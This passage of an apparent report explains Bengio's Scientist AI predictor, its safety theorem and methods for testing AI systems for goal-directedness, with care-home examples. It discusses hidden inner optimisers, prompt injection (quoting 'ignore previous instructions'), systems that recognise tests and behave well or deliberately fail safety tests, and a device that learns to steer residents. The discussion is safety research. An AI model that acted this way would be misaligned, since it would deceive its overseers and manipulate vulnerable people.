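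The design then adds a hidden variable for whether each claim is true. If a nurse wrote that a resident is steady on her feet, the predictor must also estimate the probability that the statement "the resident is steady on her feet" is true. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes this statement and others that might account for the record, such as "the nurse copied yesterday's note". The predictor estimates the probability of each, and training adjusts the predictor according to how well these estimates explain the records. A user can later query the statement and get the probability that it is true, rather than the probability that somebody would write it.

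The two can differ considerably. Suppose that half of the residents like her are steady. Nurses write "steady" in 95 per cent of notes about steady residents and, out of habit, in 50 per cent of notes about unsteady ones. After one such note, the probability that she is steady is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.66.

A second nurse, judging independently, will also write "steady" with probability 0.79. A model that imitates notes learns to produce that figure, but the home needs the 0.66.

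The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The design also assumes that the predictor will interpret plain statements as people intend them. The argument for this is that one shared meaning compresses the data best, since the same words appear in measurements, paraphrases, contradictions and claims by many different people. The paper treats this as a premise to test, for instance by giving the predictor the same claim in plain and reported form, or in translation. Care records would be a hard test because, although a pressure mat can measure when someone leaves her bed, most of a care home's information about pain, mood or loneliness comes from written notes.

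### Approximating a Bayesian posterior

The calculation about the steady resident is a small case of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a statement after taking evidence into account. Scientist AI would apply the rule to everything in its records at once. Write P₀ for the prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence, and Dₙ for a dataset of n records. The posterior is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

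the probability of statement y, given the circumstances x and all the records.

The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe what causes what, and gives shorter programs more probability. In the 2025 plan, a model that takes ten more bits to describe starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable. The predictor then reweights each model by how well it explains the records, and averages its answer over all the models that remain plausible. If a resident's falls could come from her new sleeping tablets or from her eyesight, the answer reflects both possibilities until the evidence distinguishes between them.

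Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly, so a neural network Q approximates it. Training reduces an error measure, J, which is zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question. Q can answer directly, which is quick but less reliable. It can also answer through the Explainer, which proposes several sets of intermediate statements. Q then estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages the results. The statements also serve as an explanation that a person can check.

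Safety depends on each question having only one right answer, so that the system can't choose between answers based on their effects. A question that contradicts itself has no single right answer. A conditional probability is the chance that x and y are both true divided by the chance that x is true, and if x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues propose to detect and reject such questions. When answers are self-fulfilling, more than one can also be right, and the scaffold chooses between them by written criteria.

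An honest answer in this design is calibrated and has no strategy behind it, but it can still be wrong. More computing power brings Q closer to Pₙ, but only more or better data can bring Pₙ closer to the truth.

### Training that ignores what the answers cause

The predictor's "disinterest" comes from a requirement called consequence-invariant training, under which the effects of deployed answers never shape the model. The requirement rules out influence from real effects and from those that are only predicted or desired. It applies to how error is measured, how training changes the weights, and which saved version is chosen. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing them.

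A supplier breaks this rule by installing two versions of a fall-risk score and keeping the one with the lower error. Keeping the version after which fewer residents fell also breaks it, even though everyone wants fewer falls, because this selects for predictions that reduce falls, whether or not they are accurate. The supplier may compare both versions on a fixed set of old records.

The effects of one version's predictions may appear as ordinary observations in the training data for a later version. This need not make the predictor inaccurate, as it did the fall score, whose warnings prevented the falls that would have confirmed them. The design treats a released prediction as an intervention, so the predictor can learn that the score led to precautions and that the precautions reduced falls. A supplier who retrains every month would still have to avoid choosing among the monthly versions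 based on their results.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also states the rule mathematically. If two futures are equally likely in advance, swapping them must make no difference to the training. In one example, a counter on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The system announces the probability of a step to the right, and any probability it announces between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the true one. A predictor could therefore draw the counter towards +5 while staying perfectly accurate, by announcing 75 per cent when the counter is to the left of +5 and 25 per cent when it is to the right.

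A consequence-invariant predictor can't draw the counter to +5 in this way. Doing so requires announcing 75 per cent at both +3 and −3, but left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that announces 75 per cent at +3 has to announce 25 per cent at −3. The same symmetry still allows a predictor to pull the counter back to 0 from either side, because that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse. The requirement is also hard to verify from a system's behaviour, so a buyer would need the developer's training records.

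The predictor must also be stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between questions and each answer depends only on the current question. Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal needs a persistent state, because a system has to keep track of what it is pursuing. Their own classifier suggests otherwise, since it has no memory of earlier cases but still has a preference, which comes from the double weight that shaped its fixed numbers. Statelessness makes it harder to follow a plan over many questions, but it doesn't rule out a preference. A long question can also contain the information that memory would have held. The 2025 plan notes that a hidden agent might work out its situation from the wording of a question, and suggests leaving out any reference to the AI or stipulating that its answer has no effect.

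### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The predictor never refuses to answer. Refusal is the job of the guardrail, a part of the scaffold that uses the predictor to estimate the harm an answer might do. People first specify a harmful event H. The guardrail then compares the probability of H if the scaffold releases the answer with its probability if the scaffold returns nothing:

Δ = log-odds of H with the answer − log-odds of H without it,

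where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. The guardrail therefore does care about consequences, but under a rule that people wrote and can audit.

This measure gives much more weight to an increase in a rare harm than to an equal increase in a common one. With natural logarithms, a rise in risk from 1 to 2 per cent gives Δ = 0.70, while a rise from 50 to 51 per cent gives Δ = 0.04. If α is 0.5, the scaffold withholds the first answer and releases the second, though each adds one harmed resident per hundred. The rule suits the rare disasters the design is meant to prevent, but a care home where falls are common would need another limit as well.

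The rule also assumes that returning nothing is the cautious choice. In a care home it may not be, because a withheld warning can leave a resident without precautions. The 2026 paper says that such settings need a separate analysis. A thousand answers may also each carry a risk below α and together do serious harm, so a developer has to check or assume that their combined risk stays within an acceptable limit.

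### The bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it could let dangerous answers through if the predictor consistently underestimated harm. The main theorem of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability that training produces such a predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. This increase is calculated using the posterior Pₙ because nobody has access to the true probabilities.

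The theorem sorts predictors into loss bands. Predictors in the same band have nearly the same error J, so they are about equally far from the posterior. It uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's numbers are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

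The result is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average over the bands is too.

If C_bad were 10,000 and R_shell were one in a billion, both invented values, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. If R_shell were one in 10,000 instead, the bound would be 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Nobody has measured either quantity, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that both are small.

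For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. Such harm might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

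The paper says that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the illustration is weak because it treats errors on different turns as independent. A predictor that has learned to underrate the harm of flattery would misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one predictor in a hundred had that fault, the dangerous share would be 10⁻², which is too high to offer much protection. The paper addresses this problem in general terms in an appendix, where it says that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises.

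The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. They could still become more common by accident if they shared some feature that training favours. A developer could check for this by testing whether a feature such as the size of the training updates predicts which networks behave dangerously in simulations.

Experiments could refute the claim that R_shell is small if researchers trained many predictors, searched those with similar error for dangerous behaviour, and found a lot of it. Finding none would not prove the claim. R_shell also concerns random networks, which almost never predict well, so sampling networks at random would reveal little about the accurate ones people would want to use.

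A simpler result does not use C_bad or R_shell. If training came close enough to the exact posterior, and the posterior's guarded answers were safe, the system would be safe too. The theorem also makes a claim about every earlier stage of training, where any real system will be.

### What the argument leaves out

The theorem concerns misalignment that arises inside the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* excludes a good deal else:

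- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- hostile questions and prompt injection, in which text that the system reads contains instructions meant to redirect it
- a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to produce harmful answers
- agentic scaffolds that developers build on top of the predictor
- several predictors that affect one another.

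Contextualisation may help protect against prompt injection. If a web page contained the text "ignore previous instructions", it would enter the system as a record of what the page contained rather than as an instruction for the predictor to follow. According to the paper, this protection would be only partial, because an attacker could target the contextualisation step itself.

For care, the theorem's most important limit is that it excludes honest mistakes. A score of 5 per cent for a resident whose real risk is 60 per cent may lead to a broken hip, but an isolated error like this doesn't make a predictor dangerous in the theorem's sense. The bound covers coordinated failures, so a hospital would still need ordinary evidence that the predictor is accurate.

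The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Its list of future work includes tests of contextualisation, efficient ways to approximate the posterior, and limits on R_shell for particular threats. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio still referred to Scientist AI's "design requirements". They described how the predictor could check a proposed software patch by estimating whether it would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. They gave no results from such a system.

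LawZero's research plan also includes a more modest short-term product. Bengio and colleagues wanted to train an existing language model further as a guardrail that estimates risks and briefly explains them. They acknowledged that this would offer weaker assurances than the full predictor, which would be trained from scratch so that it doesn't inherit the habits of a model that imitates people. A buyer of a product called "Scientist AI" would need to know which of the two it is, because the theorem applies only to a system that meets all the requirements.

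### Could a goal arise anyway?

Training might produce a network that contains an inner optimiser, a search process pursuing an aim that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to think this unlikely. A theory that includes a hidden agent needs a longer description, so it starts with a lower probability. A network with limited computing power would also predict less accurately if it used some of that power for secret plans.

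The point about length applies to the theories that the predictor weighs. An inner optimiser would be in the network that does the weighing, which is not guaranteed to be as simple as the theories. The point about computing power does apply to the network, but only if the secret plans take a lot of computation.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a more careful reply, which doesn't depend on ruling out an inner optimiser. To cause serious harm, such a process would have to underestimate harm in answer after answer, a coordinated pattern that is rare under the theorem, whatever produces it. Auditors could also inspect the Explainer's intermediate statements, and a false but plausible explanation should conflict with the predictor's other probabilities. The paper accepts that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, which no explanation would reveal.

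The strength of this reply depends on how accurate the estimates of C_bad and R_shell are. Also, a single inner optimiser could cause thousands of matching errors, so the calculation that assumes independent errors doesn't measure how rare such an optimiser would be.

### Asking what an agent would do

A predictor without goals can still become part of an agent if a user repeatedly asks it for the next step towards a goal and carries out each answer. A short program could replace the user in this loop, and the predictor's knowledge of how agents behave makes it useful in that role.

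The 2026 paper explains how to recover ordinary text prediction from the predictor, to show that it would keep all of a language model's abilities. The method is to give it an unfinished text and ask for the probability of each possible next word. Someone with enough access could therefore extract an imitator of human writing from the predictor and run it in a scaffold like any other language model.

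Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of the predictor can check each question and answer and block those with too high a risk of harm. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. According to the 2025 plan, dangerous subgoals may also return when a user asks for plans, since picking highly probable plans can resemble maximising a reward.

The 2026 paper states that the overall system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. Lu and Bengio deliberately put agency in an external scaffold, which receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions for the predictor to check. "Non-agentic" therefore describes only the predictor. If a supplier uses such a predictor in a product that reschedules night checks by itself, the product is agentic, and the specification should classify it that way.

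### Competition from agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay, argues that agents will outcompete tools. A tool that waits for a person to act is slower and costs more to use. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use computing time. If this is right, hardly anyone will use a safe predictor, even if one exists.

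*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that a scaffold can search databases and run calculations for the predictor, as long as the results are used only as information for the current question and the predictor isn't trained to steer the world through its requests. If a learned component chooses the searches, it must be judged by whether they make the prediction more accurate. Training the predictor on the results of its own interactions would violate the conditions of the argument.

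Bengio and colleagues describe how this could work in science. The system maintains several theories and proposes the experiment that should most reduce the uncertainty between them. Suppose that tablets and poor eyesight are equally likely explanations for a resident's falls. A trial that would give the same result under both theories provides no information, while one that would separate them completely provides one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. To learn which experiments are informative, the system generates practice cases by picking a possible experiment, drawing a theory from those that fit the evidence, and simulating the result if that theory were true. People then decide whether to run the real experiment.

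This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor can't gather information. But the predictor is still at a disadvantage in speed, and it lacks a powerful source of learning, since an agent can train directly on whether its actions worked. Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and countries favors more agentic systems, and they see global coordination as the solution.

A predictor used as a guardrail would work alongside agents instead of replacing them, but it would still have to keep up with them, because the 2025 plan requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. If agents improve faster than predictors, the guardrail will fall behind. Competition is milder in a care home, where a predictor of falls doesn't need to be more capable than an agent and the home can accept slower answers so that a nurse has time to question them.

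### Pretrained and myopic models

A pretrained language model, a text predictor not yet trained on human approval, isn't goal-directed by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because it only matches the distribution of human text. It looks like an easier way to get a system without goals, but it can imitate the many people in that text who are pursuing goals. If the prompt describes a salesman with a target to meet, the model continues as such a salesman probably would, and a scaffold can turn those continuations into actions. Scientist AI would instead treat the salesman's words as evidence about him and his product.

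Myopic training changes the reward so that each answer is rewarded only for its immediate result. This removes the incentive to give a worse answer now to gain an advantage later, and a developer could apply it to an existing chat assistant. It doesn't remove the incentive to influence the reader. If the reward is the nurse's approval of each answer, the assistant learns to win her approval, which consequence-invariant training would not allow. The bedside voice in version E could be trained myopically, with a reward each time the mat registers that the resident has lain down within a minute, and it would still learn whatever phrase gets her back into bed.

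## Testing a system for goal-directed behaviour

Someone who knows how the developer trained the bedside voice can predict that it will learn whatever gets the resident back into bed. Most buyers don't have the training records and must judge a product by what it does. A system that pursues a goal tends to bring about the same result when circumstances change, so a tester can change them and see whether it still does. If so, that is good evidence that the system has a goal, at least in the "as if" sense. A negative result is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the tester may have looked for the wrong goal or set a task that was too hard.

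### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe any system in two ways. As a device, it reacts to its inputs by a rule such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". As an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best step towards it. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour under the device description, averaged over many possible rules, and A its probability under the agent description, averaged over the possible goals. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

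P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times more probable than the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times more probable. The method tolerates some inefficiency. It still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

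The result also depends on which goals the tester allows agents to have. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The device description fitted this path better when agents could have only one fixed goal, but the same path was strong evidence of an agent when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals on the way. The calculation also has no option for "neither", so it gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither description predicted its path well.

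### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as a valve would, so the method might classify it as an agent that wants to stop water. The paper proposes instead that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

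Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it sets off to the left. The experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to the left, it has adapted. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that it slips three times out of four. A further experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse gets the same amount of cheese wherever it lands, and it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to reach the cheese.

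Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind can correctly identify which parts of a system make decisions and what goals those decisions serve. The proof assumes that every agent finds out about each change and then makes the best available choice. Real systems often do neither, so an agent that learns slowly may look like a non-agent.

The result also depends on whether the tester includes the process that made the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Most software trained by reinforcement learning stops adapting once training ends, so it too counts as an agent only if the test includes the training process. A chat assistant's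 weights don't change during use either, but it can adapt its actions to a change described in its prompt.

A tester could use this method on the bedside voice with a simulated resident who gets up when she hears it and lies down when it is silent. If the voice goes quiet after a few nights, it is adapting to keep her in bed. If it keeps talking, the tester should retrain it with the same simulated resident and see whether the new version goes quiet. The fall-risk score needs the retraining step too, because a supplier who chooses among deployed versions by their error lets the staff's reactions influence which version it keeps.

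### Scoring a two-way choice

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, instead of the yes-or-no answer that Kenton and colleagues give. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming the system pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Suppose a system repeatedly decides which of two residents to check first, and one of them clearly needs it more. The right choice has a utility U of +1 and the wrong one −1. The observer imagines an agent that pursues this goal with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. It picks option d with probability

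P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)],

where β stands for skill. At β = 0 the imaginary agent tosses a coin, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. The observer chooses the β that best fits the real system. The score is then

the average of ln P(d) over the system's choices, minus ln(1/2).

For a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average of ln P(d) is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.500, and ln(1/2) is −0.693, so the score is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). MacDermott and colleagues get the same result, rounded to 0.19, for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

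| Right choices | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 60% | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.193 |
| 0% | 0.693 |

The bottom rows are correct. A system that always checks the wrong resident first must be able to tell the two apart, because its errors are too regular to be accidental. If a tester wants to distinguish systems that do worse than chance, MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for them.

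The score measures evidence, which accumulates with each choice. At 0.193 nats per choice, the evidence from 24 choices will on average favour the goal over coin-tossing by about 100 to one. The highest possible score also rises with the number of choices, from 0.693 nats for a single two-way choice to 6.93 for ten.

### Why a score near zero proves little

A score is relative to a goal. The system that checks residents might score zero for visiting the resident with the greater need because it always goes to the nearer room, which saves the staff time. A tester who measured only need would miss that the system may be directed at saving time. MacDermott and colleagues can also search a whole class of goals, represented by a neural network, but the search may stop before it finds the goal with the highest score. The result is therefore only a lower bound, and the true score may be high even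 if the result is low.

A system that is unable to pursue a goal can look the same as one that is indifferent to it. If the mouse loses its sense of smell, it will turn left or right at random and score zero, however hungry it is. A language model that can't read a fall chart will also choose between residents at random, but that result may not hold for its next version, which may be able to read the chart.

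Easy goals also produce low scores. MacDermott and colleagues tested this by widening the target from one square to four on a grid with a cliff along one edge. The system still performed perfectly, but its score for pursuing the target fell because success is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal when many ways of moving succeed. The score stayed high when they searched for other goals, because the system always went to the nearest target squares and so seemed to aim only for those.

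The tester can't solve these problems by measuring everything, because any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model by the text it returns. The tester has to choose effects beyond the output, such as whether a resident gets up. One of their theorems shows that if a set of intermediate effects accounts for every connection between the system's choices and a later outcome, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate effects as for the outcome. A system that steers towards something next week must therefore also be steering towards something tomorrow, so the tester can choose earlier effects and need not run the test for months.

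### Language models stacking blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate incapacity from indifference. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

In an invented example, a model builds a tower of two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model could reach 17 cm by using its full abilities, and it reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is its gain over random choices divided by the largest gain it could make, which is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A weak model can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has.

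To find out what each model could do, they tested the steps separately, for instance by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task. There were four tasks, each with three to five blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using a measuring command that gives a slightly different answer each time
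- **Cognitive effort:** divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible
- **Plan and execute:** work out the same division and build it, although one move in five goes wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt
- **Combined task:** do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but instead built a poor pair of towers.

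The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and this order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Greater skill did not always come with greater effort. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

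Everitt and colleagues tested only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that a model is one-quarter non-agentic. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that skips measurements could be pursuing that goal instead. The method also works only if models do their best on the separate steps. If a model makes less effort there too, the tester underestimates its ability and gives it too high a score. The study left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the rankings are a poor guide to current systems.

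### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both the behaviour and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, as it moved through mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a marked goal. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

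Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in some mazes. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked it to collect keys, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Measuring only success would hardly have revealed this, since the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs.

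To find out why the model made mistakes, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal states. The reconstruction identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. These mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

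That figure may be too high, because a distorted map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The real maze also explained the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstruction did. When the researchers edited internal states to move the model or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link. Even so, the method gives testers some way to distinguish a system that has the wrong picture of the maze from one that isn't pursuing the goal, which is rarely possible from behaviour alone.

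### Whether the result depends on the observer

Some critics doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a score only measures how well a model of goals fits a system. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it wants the cheese now or later. Each of these goals can give a different score, and the mouse's behaviour so far may not be enough to choose between them. They add that a second mouse soon makes the calculations unmanageable, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do.

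They also doubt that examining a system's internals will reveal its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and a mouse that searches for "something yellow" may be seeking cheese without representing cheese. In their experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and had another program guess the task from the weights, but it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the work on mazes, because Arghal and colleagues read the internal states of one large model while it was working and could recover quite a lot from them.

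They also object that the measure is too permissive, because random walking can't be told apart from seeking cheese when there is no cheese in the grid. This objection seems mistaken. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. Zero is a reasonable result for a measure of evidence, because an experiment without cheese can't show whether a mouse wants any.

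In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency and argue that each of its conditions depends on a choice by the observer. A person with a stick can count as one system or two. Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could be said to have that output as its goal, so the observer needs some rule for which goals are meaningful. Whether a program that follows a fixed table of responses adapts depends on whether the observer counts any change in output as adapting or only a change in the table. They call these choices together a reference frame, and acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and not a formal proof.

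One reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since their results hold relative to the variables in the model. The comparison with speed is incomplete because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues leave even the precise definition of a frame to future work.

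Another reply is that the choice need not be arbitrary, because the purpose of the test can justify it. Someone who wants to know whether a product will steer confused residents has good reason to draw the boundary around the whole product and measure what the residents do. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would rather observe systems in realistic simulations with other agents, where a tester can look for persistence without first deciding what the goal is. Two laboratories can disagree about the same product without either making an error, unless the buyer's contract specifies the boundary, the outcomes and the changes that count.

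### Predictors that describe agents

A system can look goal-directed because it is describing someone who has a goal. Suppose a predictor receives a night's records and estimates which resident an experienced nurse will visit next. The nurse is trying to prevent falls, so good predictions of her visits will also look like attempts to prevent falls. If the nurse always makes the better choice and the predictor always gives that choice the highest probability, the predictor's top answers score the full 0.693 nats.

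The comparison of agents and devices has the same difficulty. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. The comparison would give much the same result for a network trained only to predict the moves of strong players.

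A tester can try to tell whether the aims in a predictor's answers come from the person described or from the predictor itself by changing that person. The predictor might estimate the next visit of a careless nurse, or of a manager who wants to save on overtime. If the answers change to match each person's aims, the aims probably come from the description. If they keep favouring the same result whoever the person is, the predictor may have a preference of its own.

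Another useful check is to vary what the system is told about how its answer will be used. The tester asks for the probability of a fall in old cases, whose outcomes the answer can no longer affect. In some versions of the question, the tester says that the home will use the answer to set staffing levels, and in others that it will delete the answer unread. A disinterested predictor should give the same probability in both. Language models also react to irrelevant changes of wording, so the tester needs many neutral rewordings to measure how much the answers vary from wording alone.

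Passing both checks would support a claim about the predictor, but not about the product built around it. If a scaffold sends staff wherever the predictor expects the experienced nurse to go, the product steers towards fewer falls. Residents get the same visits whether the goal of reducing falls was the predictor's or the nurse's.

### Systems that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in the test as it would in use. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with goals its developers didn't intend might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those goals. Even without a secret plan, a system whose training included many tidy exam questions may have learned to respond differently to text that looks like them.

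Passing a test is weaker evidence if products can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in ten products of a certain kind steers its users, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those and never flags the others. A product that passes then has a 2.2 per cent chance of being one that steers. If half of the steering products recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 40 per cent of them, and the chance after a pass is 6.3 per cent. If all of them do, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent, the same as before the test.

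The risk that a system will recognise a test depends on its inputs. Version A of the fall-risk software receives only records and mat signals, so a tester can replay last month's real inputs, which are no different from those in ordinary use. A chat assistant receives free text, which may reveal a test through invented names, unusually neat records or a question the assistant has encountered in a published test. It is better to use real records with the names changed and to run unannounced checks during normal work. A difference between the results of announced and unannounced tests would be a warning sign, but similar results don't rule out a system that recognises both.

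### What a tester can certify

If the bedside voice keeps changing its methods so that the simulated resident stays in bed, the tester can certify that it steers towards that result, whatever is happening inside it. But nobody can certify from behaviour alone that a system has no goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new surroundings from its past behaviour, even assuming that the agent is guided by a model of the world.

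A tester can certify a narrower claim, for example that version 2.1 of a product, tested with the settings it was delivered with, showed no sign of steering residents towards staying in bed in 300 simulated nights, even when the laboratory changed the effects of its advice. If those nights are independent and representative, the true rate of steering could still be as high as about 1 per cent per night, at 95 per cent confidence. The certificate wouldn't cover rarer situations, other goals or the next update.

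The laboratory should also show that its test can detect steering. It could train 20 copies of the product to keep residents in bed, mix them with ordinary copies, and have testers who don't know which is which try to find them. A clean result for the real product is some evidence that it doesn't steer if the testers find 18 of the 20, but very little if they find only three. Hidden goals that arise by accident may be harder to detect than planted ones, so even a score of 18 probably overstates how often the test would catch them.

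For version A, this test and the supplier's design and training records could together justify a fairly strong statement, because the score has few inputs and the tester can replay them exactly. For a chat assistant that talks freely with residents, the tester should limit the certificate to the goals and situations tested and refuse to sign one that just says "non-agentic".

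## Lines already drawn in health and care

Medical regulators classify software by what it takes in, who uses its output and how much time that person has. A supplier can document all of these, and none requires testing the software for goals. Someone defining non-agentic AI for health and care can borrow several of these distinctions, but has to know what each one measures, because nobody designed them to measure agency.

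### Decision support outside device law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Some decision support is exempt. The agency explains which in guidance dated 29 January, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria it interprets come from a law that Congress passed in December 2016, as the FDA notes. Exempt software has to meet all four:

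1. **Inputs:** it is not meant to analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. **Information:** it is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
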